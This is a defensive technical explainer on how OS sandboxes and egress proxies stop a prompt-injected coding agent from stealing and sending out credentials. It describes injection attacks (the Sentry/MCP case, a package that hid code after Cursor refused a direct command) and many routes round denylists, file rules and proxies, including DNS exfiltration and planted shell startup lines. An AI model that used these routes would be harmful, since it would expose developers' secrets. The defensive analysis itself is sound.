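# Sandboxes and network proxies for coding agents: how they block credential theft, and what gets past them

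## What a coding agent can reach and where its actions can be checked

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands through software that carries out its requests. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. These agents often work on a developer's own machine, where they can reach the developer's files and network connection. An outsider who plants text where an agent will read it may therefore get the agent to collect passwords or keys and send them away. One defence, which acts when a command runs, combines a sandbox with an egress proxy. The sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces on a process and every process it starts. All outgoing traffic must pass through the proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows or refuses it.

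### From model output to running command

A language model produces only text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into file reads, commands and web requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a closing message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command in a certain directory. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a closing message, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

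When the harness starts a command, the command runs with the permissions of the user who started the harness. Ordinary file permissions separate one user from another, but they do little to separate programs run by the same user. A script that the agent starts can therefore read the private SSH keys that the user logs in to other machines with, cloud credential files, and access tokens for code-hosting services. It usually also receives a copy of the user's environment variables, where developers often keep more keys, and it can contact any server that the user can. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, notes that secrets are often also in the workspace, the project directory where the agent works, for example in configuration files that hold service tokens.

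An agent can also reach these files without shell commands. Claude Code, for example, has built-in tools that read and edit files from within the harness. A command sandbox covers only shell commands, and according to guidance from the University of Vermont, a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

### Indirect prompt injection

The harness feeds command output and file contents back into the prompt, so the model reads material from strangers alongside its user's messages. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. NVIDIA lists repositories, pull requests, git histories and the instruction files that agents load from a project as places where attackers can plant such instructions. Another is the output of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard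 for connecting agents to outside services.

In June 2026 Tenet Security, a firm that secures autonomous agents, published an attack of this last kind. It uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. Websites that use Sentry carry a public key in their page code, by design, and anyone with that key can submit a report. The attacker submits a fake report whose text imitates Sentry's advice on fixing errors. When a developer later asks the agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report over MCP and runs the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets and put its success rate at 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

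That 85% is the vendor's own figure, and it combines several products without showing how each performed. Tenet also counted at least 2,388 organisations with usable public keys, which measures exposure rather than the number of victims. The same account reports that agents ran the planted code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data, a finding that is more useful for choosing a defence.

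A project's set-up script can also steal credentials, without any error-tracking service. Suppose a developer clones an unfamiliar repository and asks the agent to get the project running. The project's instructions call for a set-up script, so the agent asks the harness to run it. The script does some ordinary installation work, but it also opens `~/.aws/credentials`, the file where Amazon's command-line tools store access keys for cloud accounts, and posts the contents to an outside server. Nothing looks odd until the script opens that file, since many projects need a set-up script and running it is a reasonable way to do what the developer asked.

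### Three places to stop the script

A defender could stop this theft at three points, and the information available at each is quite different.

| Checkpoint | When it acts | What it has to go on | What the set-up script presents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Before the model requests a command | The text in the prompt | A plausible instruction to run a script, whose contents the model may not have read |
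| A check on the command text | After the request, before the command starts | The command line the model wrote | The script's name, with no mention of credentials |
| Enforcement by the kernel | While the command runs | Each attempt to open a file or a connection | An attempt to open the credentials file, then one to contact an outside server |

Models sometimes refuse to run suspicious commands, but an attacker can hide the same commands in a package that the agent installs. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes how its researchers attacked Cursor through a fake Python project for a talk in August 2025. They first posted an issue on the project's page urging the reader to run a command that would download and execute remote code. Cursor warned the user and declined. The researchers then moved the download into the setup file of a harmless-looking package and opened a pull request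 that added the package to the project's dependencies. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, the agent installed the dependencies to test the changes, and the hidden code ran.

This was one product on one constructed repository, and later models may be more careful. But the second attack relied on more than poor judgement, because the pull request gave the model the name of a package and the harmful part was elsewhere. A more cautious model could read every script before running it, but installing a typical project brings in code from many packages, and the model would have to read all of that too. Refusals can also help an attacker. In a later laboratory test that SecurityWeek describes, Tenet set one AI session to attack another and found that each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept.

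The next opportunity to check an action comes when the harness receives the proposed command. Many harnesses compare it with a denylist (commands to refuse) and an allowlist (commands to run without asking). They ask the user about everything else, and after enough prompts the user tends to approve without reading. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, argue that this leaves the denylist as the main safeguard, and they set out to measure how well it works. In one of their examples, a project has six rules meant to keep an agent from printing files of secret settings. The rules name six common commands for viewing or searching text. Standard tools for copying and comparing files can print the same contents, and the rules miss them because they match a command's text rather than its effect.

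Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public repositories that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode (an open-source agent). Their tool, ShellSieve, asks a language model which of seven file operations a command can perform: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. It then runs each suggestion in a sandbox on marked files and checks whether the effect occurred. If a suggestion fails, ShellSieve returns it to the model for repair, up to five times. The study counts a denylist as fragile for an operation if it blocks one command that performs the operation but allows another that does the same.

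For each kind of file operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the denylists that target it were fragile. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, misreads this range as varying by class of bypass. To block reading fully, a defender would have to add an average of 217 commands to a list. Some of the gaps come from commands that few people know. Others come from versatile commands that, Chen and Lin suggest, authors leave off the list because developers need them for harmless work. Commands that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 denylists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one.

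The study may overcount fragile denylists because it infers what each list was meant to block from its entries, without asking the people who wrote them. A list written only to prevent one common accident therefore counts as fragile too. Most of the lists also come from small projects, with 1,629 of the 1,709 in repositories that had fewer than 100 stars. The study may also miss fragile lists, because ShellSieve tried only single commands and could report only bypasses its model generated, which is why Chen and Lin call their rates a lower bound. Professionally maintained lists can have gaps too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can execute arbitrary code and need a closer check by an AI judge, and Chen and Lin found that it omitted a standard text-processing utility that can start a shell. Adversa AI, another security firm, got past the text checks of ten of the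 eleven open-source agents it tested, according to The Hacker News' *GuardFall Exposes Open-Source AI Coding Agents to Decades-Old Shell Injection Risks* (2026).

The set-up script does not need a substitute command, because the harness receives only a line that names the script, and the credentials file is named only inside the script. A denylist of every command that can read a file would still let the script start unless it also blocked all scripts, and an agent that cannot run project code is of little use to a developer. NVIDIA notes that, in general, a harness can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot monitor or control what happens once a subprocess takes over.

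A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, whatever language it uses and however many other programs stand between it and the agent. A sandbox enforces its rules at that point. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's restrictions apply to every child process of a shell command, so the set-up script cannot escape them by starting a second program to read files for it.

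Enforcement at this level is limited because the kernel can't tell why a command opens a file or contacts a server. A legitimate deployment tool opens `~/.aws/credentials` in the same way as a malicious program. Someone must therefore decide in advance which paths and servers a command may use, and permissions that are too broad will also allow the theft of credentials.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

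Suppose the sandbox restricts files but leaves the network open. The set-up script cannot read the cloud credentials in the home directory, but it can read the workspace, because the agent needs that access to work. The script can then send the source code, and any tokens the project keeps there, to any server. An attacker can also use the open network to connect to the machine remotely and look for further weaknesses by hand.

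If the sandbox restricts the network but not file access, the script can read the credentials but can't send them anywhere. It can, however, write to a file that the user's shell executes on start-up. The next time the developer opens a terminal, the planted lines run outside the sandbox with the developer's ordinary network access and can send the credentials out. NVIDIA describes similar routes through programs planted in a user's personal program directory and through altered settings that redirect git traffic. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the announcement of Claude Code's sandbox, also argues that both limits are needed, because a compromised agent could send out SSH keys if the network were unrestricted, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if file access were unrestricted.

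Anthropic's own documentation warns that any arrangement that permits outgoing traffic can still leak data the agent can read. The announcement's claim that even a successful injection "is fully isolated" with both limits in place is therefore too strong. Under both limits, the set-up script has to find a secret in the readable files and a permitted server that will accept it. This leaves the script far fewer options than it had at first, and how many depends on the rules the user or the vendor has chosen.

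### The threat model

A defence of this kind should start from the assumption that an attacker already steers the model. Chen and Lin study a demanding version, in which the attacker can dictate the commands the agent proposes and knows all the rules, but does not yet have a shell on the machine. Knowing the rules is realistic where a project stores them in the same repository as its code. NVIDIA also advises designers to "assume prompt injection". It then no longer matters much whether the Sentry attack succeeds 85% or 5% of the time, because the sandbox and the proxy have to hold when the injection works. Rashidi adds that an attacker who has captured the model gains nothing from an action that the execution layer refuses, and that even a perfectly well-behaved model can do damage if nothing around it limits what it can do.

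The organisers of the hacking contest Pwn2Own applied the same distinction when they added a category for coding agents at their Berlin event in 2026. Rashidi reports that an entry had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent through ordinary use, and that manipulating the model without crossing a security boundary did not count. Contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

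The defence works only if the kernel, the proxy and whoever writes the rules remain trustworthy. The harness is an awkward case because it runs outside the command sandbox. A flaw in Claude Code, since patched, let a malicious repository send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, while the harness was loading the project and before the user had confirmed trust in it. Limits on shell commands do not apply at that stage. They also do little to prevent harm that an agent can do within its permissions. For example, a manipulated agent can write a security hole into the project it is editing, using the same write access that its work requires.

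## How the operating system blocks a credential read

To steal the cloud keys, the set-up script has to open `~/.aws/credentials`. It makes a system call, a request to the kernel, and passes the path as text. The kernel follows the path one directory at a time, finds the file, and checks whether the file's permissions allow the process's user to read it. The script runs as the developer, who owns the file, so on an unprotected machine the kernel allows the request. It returns a file descriptor, a number that the script then uses to read the contents.

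A sandbox can block a credential read in two ways. It can change the directory tree that the kernel searches, so that the kernel doesn't find the credential file, or it can add another permission check. Bubblewrap, on Linux, changes the tree. Landlock, also on Linux, and Seatbelt, the macOS kernel sandbox, add a check.

### A directory tree without the file

Linux assembles its directory tree from mounts, which each attach a file system at some path. A Linux namespace gives a process its own view of files, network interfaces or processes, and a mount namespace gives it its own list of mounts. Processes in different mount namespaces therefore see distinct directory trees, as the Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)* explains, so two programs can ask for the same path and get different files.

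bubblewrap is a tool that starts a program in fresh namespaces without administrator rights. It fills the new tree with bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear at a second location. A bind mount copies nothing, so when the agent edits a file in the workspace it edits the real project. bubblewrap can make each bind mount writable or read-only. Mounting normally requires administrator rights, so bubblewrap first creates a user namespace, in which an ordinary user holds those rights over the new view only. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block this step by default, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* tells users how to add an exception for bubblewrap.

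If the new tree contains the system's programs and the workspace but nothing from `~/.aws`, the kernel finds no `.aws` entry when it looks in the home directory. The script receives the error "No such file or directory", just as it would if the credentials file had never existed. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a hardened configuration of Claude Code that works this way.

There are two ways to build such a tree. In *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, a developer starts with an empty tree and binds in the system's programs and libraries, some files from `/etc`, a few items from the home directory, and the current project. The developer found this list by experiment and recommends running the agent, seeing what breaks, and tracing its file-related system calls to find what it needs. Forgetting a directory with this method usually breaks a command rather than exposing a secret.

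The other way is to start with the whole file system visible and hide parts of it. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) presents a runtime that executes coding agents' commands in a sandbox. On Linux, the runtime mounts the whole file system read-only and covers every home directory with an empty temporary file system. It then puts back some compilers and the agent's copy of the workspace. It also restores parts of the directory used by Cargo, Rust's package manager, but leaves out the file that holds Cargo's credentials.

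The order of these steps matters because bubblewrap applies mounts one after another. An early version of Aegis OS mounted an empty `/tmp` after placing the workspaces there, which hid them. Zhao found that, as a result, the Linux tests for credential theft and for writes outside the workspace had been passing without testing the sandbox's protections. A test that checks only whether a secret leaked can pass when the sandbox is broken and commands fail to run, so it also needs to check that an ordinary command still works.

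### Landlock and seccomp

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process limit its own access to directories and TCP ports. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's documentation, describes how a launcher uses it. The launcher first creates a ruleset listing the kinds of action to control, such as reading files. Landlock will deny these actions unless a rule allows them. The launcher then adds rules, each allowing certain actions in a directory and everything below it. Next it gives up the ability to gain extra privileges, so it cannot, for example, get an administrator's rights by running a program that has them. Finally it applies the ruleset to itself and starts the command.

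When the script now tries to open the credentials file, the kernel finds no rule that allows reading it and refuses. The script can still confirm that the file exists and see its size, because Landlock cannot yet restrict the call that looks up a file's details. Landlock also exempts files that a process opened before the limits took effect, so a launcher has to close any sensitive files before it runs the command.

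Landlock rules can only grant access, which is an important limitation for protecting credentials. Within a ruleset, one grant anywhere along the path is enough, so a rule that allows reading the home directory also allows reading `~/.aws`, and a rule further down cannot revoke that access. A process can stack several rulesets, all of which must permit an action, but each ruleset still consists only of grants. To exclude one subdirectory, the launcher must therefore grant access to all its neighbours separately and add a rule for any directory that appears later.

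Landlock cannot currently let a sandbox write to the home directory while blocking writes to `~/.ssh`, according to *Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, a patch series proposed on the Linux kernel mailing list. The patches would let a rule on a subdirectory ignore the rights granted to its parent directories. In Salaün's documentation, dated March 2026, the call that adds a rule does not accept this option.

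Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, encountered the same limit with ZTAC, a macOS prototype that confines both the agent and the programs it starts. ZTAC protects individual files inside an otherwise open workspace. Commey concludes that Landlock could not provide this protection in a Linux version, which would need another mechanism, such as a view of the workspace that omits the protected files. Mount namespaces can provide that view.

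Landlock's controls also depend on the kernel version. It first appeared in Linux 5.13 and has gained controls since. Every version of Landlock can block reading, but the first two cannot stop a program from emptying a file, even one it may not write to. Salaün advises programs to enforce whatever the running kernel supports, so the same agent may have weaker protection on an older kernel, and its user may not notice.

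seccomp, a kernel filter on the system calls a process may make, adds something different. The filter sees which call a program is making and the call's arguments as plain numbers. For a request to open a file, the relevant argument is the memory address of the path, and the filter cannot follow that address to read the text. It therefore can't distinguish the credentials file from the project's README.

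A seccomp filter can refuse a whole type of request. Claude Code has an optional one that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. The filter can identify these sockets because a socket's type is a plain number. Without this block, a script that can't open a file might get around the file rules by asking a program with more access to open it. Anthropic warns that allowing access to the socket of Docker, a service for running containers, effectively gives sandboxed commands access to the host system.

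### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt takes its rules from a file called a profile. Each rule allows or denies an operation, such as reading or writing files, and can apply to one exact path, a directory and everything in it, or every path that matches a pattern. A profile can therefore deny access to one file in a directory while allowing access to the rest.

Zhao prints the profile that Aegis OS uses. It first allows everything, then denies all writes, then allows writes to the agent's workspace and a few other places. After that, it uses patterns to deny reads from any directory named `.ssh`, `.aws` or `.kube`, among others, wherever the directory is. The path `~/.aws/credentials` matches both the first rule, which allows everything, and the later rule that denies reads from `.aws`. Seatbelt applies the last matching rule, so the kernel blocks the read. Apache Magpie reports that the script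 typically gets the error "Operation not permitted".

In Seatbelt, the last matching rule decides, so it is easy to put rules in the wrong order. A profile that denies the home directory and then allows the project inside it leaves the project readable. Reversing the two rules blocks the project too. In ZTAC's own policy, the first matching rule decides, so its compiler writes the rules into the Seatbelt profile in reverse order. Commey tested 52 combinations of path and access against both the policy and real Seatbelt file opens. All gave the results specified beforehand, including three where the policy and Seatbelt differ on purpose.

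Seatbelt follows any symbolic links before it checks a path against its rules, so a symbolic link with a harmless name doesn't get past a rule that blocks the credentials file, though some other kinds of alias do.

Agent sandboxes on macOS usually use `sandbox-exec`, a command that runs a program under a given profile. Apple marks `sandbox-exec` as deprecated, meaning it discourages new use and may remove the command, but Commey notes that deployed agent sandboxes still rely on it. If Apple removed it, their vendors would need another way to confine an arbitrary command.

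### Restricted tokens on Windows

Windows gives each process an access token that lists the user and groups the process acts for. When the process opens a file, Windows checks the token against the file's permissions. A restricted token is a copy of the token with fewer rights. It can carry a second list of identities, in which case Windows also checks that list and grants access only if both checks succeed. With such a token, the script could open the credentials file only if the file's permissions also allowed an identity on the second list. One variant applies the second check only to writes, so the script could still read the file.

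### What child processes inherit

On all three systems, the script cannot get around the block by starting a second program to read the file, because a new process inherits its parent's limits.

With bubblewrap, the new process runs in the same mount namespace and sees the same reduced directory tree. If an empty file system covers the home directory, the script might try to unmount it to reach the files underneath, but bubblewrap drops the privileges needed to do so before it starts the command. The script might then create another user namespace to regain those privileges, but the kernel keeps the inherited mounts locked together, so the script still can't unmount the empty file system.

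Every later descendant of a process inherits its Landlock limits, and a process can add restrictions but never remove them. Salaün compares this to seccomp, whose filters child processes also inherit. Seatbelt profiles carry over to child processes too, and on Windows a new process normally receives a copy of its parent's token.

Only descendants of the sandboxed process inherit its restrictions. A program already running outside the sandbox, such as an editor or Docker's background service, keeps its full access, and so does anything it starts on the script's behalf. Commey goes further than most designs and forbids commands in ZTAC to start any process. This also prevents a leftover background process from interfering with later commands. But many build tools and test runners start other programs, so an ordinary project could not run under this rule without changes.

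### Three read policies

These mechanisms enforce whatever path rules someone sets, so whether the theft succeeds depends on those rules. A sandbox could let commands read the whole computer, which is close to Claude Code's default. It could instead block only the directories known to hold credentials, or block the home directory except for the project.

| Secret | Read everything | Deny known credential directories | Deny home, re-allow the project |
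|---|---|---|---|
| `~/.aws/credentials` | Readable | Blocked | Blocked |
| A key at an unusual path | Readable | Readable, unless the list happens to cover it | Blocked if it is in the home directory |
| A `.env` file in the workspace | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| A key in an environment variable | Available | Available | Available |

Under the first policy, the sandbox limits writing but lets the script read the AWS keys. Anthropic says its default leaves `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/` readable, and advises users to add them to the list of denied paths. Until they do, only the network limits can stop the script from sending the keys out.

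The second policy stops the script in the example, but someone has to know where every tool keeps its secrets. Many tools store them in single files directly in the home directory, which a short list of blocked directories misses. Zhao modelled a sandbox that blocks `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.gnupg`, and reports that four of ten attempted credential reads still succeeded. The exposed files held tokens for publishing JavaScript and Python packages, logins for remote servers, and passwords saved by git. These files show the gap in the list, but the exact score is doubtful, because seven of the ten locations in Zhao's main test lie outside the three blocked directories, and the description doesn't explain how the sandbox blocked six reads.

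In tests that Zhao designed and ran, Aegis OS blocked all ten reads on both macOS and Linux. One of the ten was a key in a made-up folder, `~/custom_vault`, which stood for a location nobody had anticipated. But the macOS profile has a rule that names `custom_vault`, so the macOS result is no evidence that a list of patterns can catch an unknown path. On Linux, the empty home directory hid the key without any rule about that folder, which is much better support for the third policy.

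Denying the home directory also hides the developer's other projects and any secrets in them. Anthropic's two-line configuration for this denies `~/` and allows `.`, the current directory. The second line works only in the project's own settings file, because in the user's general settings the dot refers to Claude Code's configuration directory, and the project becomes unreadable. A key kept outside the home directory, for example on a shared drive, stays readable unless the configuration denies that location too.

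The third policy takes more work to use because home directories often also hold compilers, package caches and git settings, and builds fail without access to them. Each exception then needs care, as with the Cargo credentials file. Some commands also need a secret to work. Apache Magpie's configuration denies access to the directory where `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, keeps its token, so `gh` has to run outside the sandbox. This keeps the token away from other commands but leaves `gh` unconfined.

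None of the three policies protects a `.env` file of passwords and keys in the workspace, because they all let commands read the whole directory. Commey tested ZTAC with and without file-by-file rules in its sandbox for commands, and seven more of the 74 scripted attacks succeeded without them. The rules stop a program in the workspace from reading `.env` or files that look like private keys. However, the application under development may need its `.env` file to start, so its tests could fail inside the sandbox.

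*Sandboxing AI agents in Linux* accepts that project secrets may leak and suggests separate API keys for each project. A stolen key then gives access to only one project's services, and the developer can revoke it without disrupting other projects.

None of these policies protect secrets in environment variables, because a script inherits the variables from the harness without opening a file. The secrets have to be removed before the command starts. Anthropic offers a setting that removes its own and cloud providers' credentials from the variables that commands receive, but tokens for other services may remain. Apache Magpie starts Claude Code itself through a wrapper that removes variables that look like credentials. Aegis OS and ZTAC clear the environment for each command they run.

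Removing a key from the environment doesn't protect it if the script can read the file that set the variable. Apache Magpie points out that such keys often come from `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. The first two read policies normally allow reads of that file. The bubblewrap script in *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux* also binds `~/.bashrc` into the sandbox's otherwise sparse home directory, so a key written there would still be readable after the variable was removed.

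### Why the sandbox limits writes as well

A script with unrestricted write access can plant commands in `~/.bashrc`, and it can also get around a read rule by renaming the protected file. Renaming a file doesn't require reading it, so a script that isn't allowed to read `.env` could give it a harmless name and then read it under that name. Seatbelt treats a rename as a write to the original file, so Commey makes every rule that restricts reading deny writing too. Landlock refuses to move a file to a directory where the process would have more access to it than before.

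The agent's own settings also need protection, because the harness reads the sandbox's rules from ordinary files. A command that could edit those files could give commands in a later session access to the credentials. Claude Code combines the lists of paths from its user, project and organisation settings, so an entry added to any one of these files can let commands read more. Anthropic says that the sandbox blocks writes to all of them.

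The project's settings file is inside the workspace, where commands can otherwise write freely, so the sandbox has to block writes to that one file. A read-only bind mount or a later rule in a Seatbelt profile can do this, but Landlock alone cannot once it has granted write access to the whole workspace. Claude Code makes the same kind of exception for git's linked worktrees, which are extra working copies that share one repository. Commands may write to the shared `.git` directory so that commits work, but not to its `config` file or `hooks` folder, because git runs programs that are named in `config` or stored in `hooks`.

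## How outgoing traffic is forced through a proxy

Under all three read policies, the set-up script can still read some secrets, such as a `.env` file in the workspace, so the sandbox also has to control where the script can send them. The simplest control is to switch the network off. Zhao modelled a sandbox without a proxy and made ten attempts to send a token out of it. All ten succeeded with the network on and none with it off, but without a network the agent also could not install dependencies or call outside services. An egress proxy lets only selected requests through, provided programs in the sandbox cannot bypass it.

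### Why a proxy address is only a request

Many programs read a proxy's address from environment variables. `HTTP_PROXY` is for unencrypted web requests, `HTTPS_PROXY` is for encrypted ones, and `ALL_PROXY` is for any kind. If the relevant variable is set, the program connects to the proxy and asks it to forward the traffic. Anthropic says that curl, npm and git over HTTPS do this, while plain ssh and most database drivers ignore the variables.

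Each program's own code determines whether it reads the proxy variables, because the kernel doesn't enforce them. A script can delete them, set its download tool to ignore them, or open a connection directly. Willison writes in *httpjail*, a note on a tool that confines a program's web traffic, that "well-behaving software" uses the variables to determine where to send requests. A malicious script can bypass the proxy, so the sandbox also has to block every other route. A program that doesn't use the proxy then can't connect at all.

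### An empty network with one way out

On Linux, sandboxes usually block the other routes with a network namespace, the counterpart of the mount namespace that bubblewrap uses for files. A new network namespace has no link to the outside and contains only a loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to communicate with each other at 127.0.0.1. This loopback is separate from the host's. Upsun, a cloud hosting company, notes that TCP (which carries most web traffic), UDP (which sends separate packets without a connection) and DNS (which turns domain names into IP addresses) all fail in such a namespace.

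The proxy runs on the host, so the namespace cuts the command off from the proxy too. A Unix domain socket can bridge the gap. Programs find this kind of socket by a path in the file system, so a process in an empty network namespace can still connect to one if the sandbox's directory tree includes the socket's file. However, curl and npm expect a proxy at a network address, which means that the sandbox also needs a relay to translate. The full chain works like this:

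1. The launcher starts the proxy on the host, where it listens on a local port.
2. A relay on the host creates a Unix socket and forwards whatever arrives there to the proxy.
3. The launcher creates the empty namespace and keeps the socket's file visible inside it.
4. A second relay, inside the namespace, listens on a loopback port and forwards whatever arrives there to the Unix socket.
5. The launcher points the proxy variables at that loopback port and starts the command.

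Aegis OS works this way. Claude Code carries the traffic with socat, a general-purpose relay program. Codex builds the same chain and fails closed if it finds no local proxy, according to the source change *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*.

Aegis OS runs several agents on one machine, each with its own identity at the proxy. Every sandbox can see the other agents' sockets, and its read-only view of the file system doesn't stop a program from connecting to them. A command could therefore use another agent's network permissions. To prevent this, Aegis OS also requires each connection to present a random token that belongs to its sandbox.

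### HTTP CONNECT and SOCKS

Programs use two main protocols to tell a proxy where to connect. With HTTP CONNECT, the program sends a line of text that names a host and port, such as `CONNECT pypi.org:443`. If the proxy accepts, it opens a TCP connection to that host, replies with a success code, and then copies bytes in both directions. The program sets up encryption through this tunnel, so the proxy can pass the traffic along without decrypting it. For unencrypted web requests, the program usually skips this step and sends the proxy the whole request, including the full URL.

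SOCKS is a proxy protocol that isn't limited to web traffic. In version 5, the program sends a short binary request that gives the destination as an IP address or a domain name. This version can also carry UDP. Codex's proxy supports both HTTP and SOCKS. By default it listens for HTTP on port 3128 and for SOCKS on port 8081, according to *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.3*, a repackaged copy of the proxy's code and documentation.

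The HTTP and SOCKS proxies need the same rules. Claude Code lets users replace its built-in proxy with their own for either protocol or both. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can connect to either proxy, so if a user replaces only one, Claude Code's domain lists on the other don't limit traffic through the replacement.

With CONNECT, the program normally sends the domain name and leaves the lookup to the proxy. A program using SOCKS may try to look up the name first, which fails in an empty network namespace because it can't reach a DNS server. Leaving lookups to the proxy prevents the sandbox from using DNS directly, but whoever controls an allowed domain can then direct the proxy to a private address that only the host can reach by changing the domain's DNS record.

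Claude Code's proxy checks whether a hostname is allowed, then looks up its address, and refuses to connect if the name resolves only to local addresses. These include 169.254.169.254, where cloud machines fetch information about themselves, often including temporary credentials. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar check in Codex, which also blocks hostnames whose lookup fails or times out. OpenAI calls the check best-effort because a hostile DNS server could give a public address for the check and a private one for the connection. To prevent this, the proxy would have to connect to the same address it checked.

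### The script's post, hop by hop

Suppose the set-up script has read a secret and uses curl to post it over HTTPS to `collector.example`, a server that the policy doesn't allow. The request gets as far as the proxy:

1. curl finds `HTTPS_PROXY` and, without looking up `collector.example`, connects to the relay's port on the sandbox's own loopback interface.
2. curl sends a CONNECT request for `collector.example`, port 443. The relay copies it into the Unix socket.
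3. The relay on the host passes the request to the proxy.
4. The proxy reads the hostname, finds no rule that allows it, and replies with the error code 403. It makes no connection to the server.
5. The reply travels back through both relays, and curl stops with an error.

The secret never leaves the sandbox, because curl would send it only after the tunnel opened. If the script used unencrypted HTTP, the secret could reach the proxy in the request, but the proxy would not forward it.

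If the script ignores the variables and connects directly, the lookup of `collector.example` fails. If it uses the server's IP address instead, the kernel returns "Network is unreachable". These errors help with troubleshooting, since a 403 comes from the proxy's rules and an unreachable network usually means that a tool has ignored the proxy.

In an interactive Claude Code session, a request for an unlisted host normally waits for the user to approve or refuse it. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through unless the user or an administrator has locked the list of allowed hosts. The traffic still has to pass through the proxy, but that alone doesn't stop it from carrying stolen credentials to an unlisted host.

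Zhao tested both routes against Aegis OS. For each of ten unlisted domains, curl first tried to send a secret's placeholder through the proxy, then tried to connect directly to a listener on the same machine. The proxy returned a 403 each time, and on macOS the kernel blocked the direct attempts with "Operation not permitted". Zhao reports that the attacks also failed on Linux. The results help confirm that the two parts work together, but all ten domains test the same default refusal, so they cover fewer than ten distinct cases. The sandbox also never held the real token, so the token would not have reached the listener even if the direct connection had succeeded. The kernel's error is therefore better evidence of the network block than the token's absence.

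### One permitted port on macOS

macOS has no network namespaces. The command stays on the host's network, and Seatbelt refuses its connections. The profile that Zhao prints denies all outgoing connections and then allows one exact port on localhost, where the proxy listens. The command can reach that port directly, so this design needs no relay or Unix socket.

The rule names one port rather than all of localhost, which matters because databases, debuggers and other services on a developer's machine also listen there. Developers sometimes need sandboxed commands to reach these services, for example to test code against a local database. Claude Code's `allowLocalBinding` setting permits this on macOS by opening every localhost port to sandboxed commands. Anthropic warns that a command could then use a service without a password, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox. On Linux the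 setting has no effect because each sandboxed command has its own private localhost, so a command that needs a direct connection to the host's database has to run outside the sandbox.

Seatbelt also has to restrict name lookups. Programs on macOS usually look up names through a system service called mDNSResponder, which has its own network access. Zhao's profile doesn't let the command use that service.

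### Firewall rules for one user account

An administrator can also make the proxy compulsory by giving the agent its own user account. The Linux firewall can match an outgoing packet by the account whose process sent it. One rule lets the agent's account reach the proxy's local port, and another rejects everything else the account sends. The proxy runs under a different account, so these rules don't affect its connections.

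Every program the agent starts normally runs under the same account, so the same rules apply to it. But the agent can escape the rules if it is allowed to run commands as another user. It can also use a service that runs under another account to send data for it. DNS is easy to miss, because many Linux systems run a local lookup service under its own account, and the rules must also stop the agent from reaching that service. Setting up the account and the rules requires administrator rights, which bubblewrap doesn't need.

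httpjail combines a proxy with a firewall. Willison explains that it sets the proxy variables and, on Linux, adds rules through nftables, the system's firewall software, to deny other network access. By default, the first release in September 2025 permitted all DNS traffic on UDP port 53 and blocked everything else except HTTP and HTTPS. Later releases may treat DNS differently, so anyone relying on httpjail should test the version they install.

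Unrestricted DNS leaves a gap because a lookup can carry data out even if no connection follows. The sender puts the data in the domain name, and the query travels to the server that answers for that domain. A trusted local lookup service doesn't prevent this, since it passes the name on.

A firewall can also limit outgoing traffic without a proxy. OpenAI offers an example development container for Codex with a firewall that allows connections only to destinations on an allowlist. These firewalls generally match IP addresses, so they work poorly for websites that change addresses or share them with other sites. They suit traffic that an HTTP proxy can't carry, such as UDP commands to laboratory instruments at fixed addresses.

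### Landlock's port rules

Landlock can restrict network connections too, but less precisely. Version 4 of its interface, added in Linux 6.7, lets a launcher list the TCP ports a process may connect to. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that these rules check only the port number and don't restrict UDP. The paper's defence, CompGuard, therefore adds a seccomp filter that blocks UDP sockets and the raw sockets that let a program build its own packets.

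Filtering by port number leaves a gap even for TCP. If the proxy listens on local port 3128, a Landlock rule that allows port 3128 also permits connections to that port on an attacker's server. An ordinary seccomp filter can't block only the outside connections, because it can't read the destination address. Shah and Kathrotia write that CompGuard restricts TCP to the local proxy, but they don't explain how it blocks the same port on other machines. Their tests don't show whether it does, because all the listeners were on the local machine. An empty network namespace avoids this gap because it has no route to an outside server on any port.

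### Side routes

The three main designs close most of the same side routes, but each needs extra care in different places.

| Side route | Empty Linux namespace | Seatbelt profile with one port | Firewall rule on the agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IP address | No route | Refused | Rejected |
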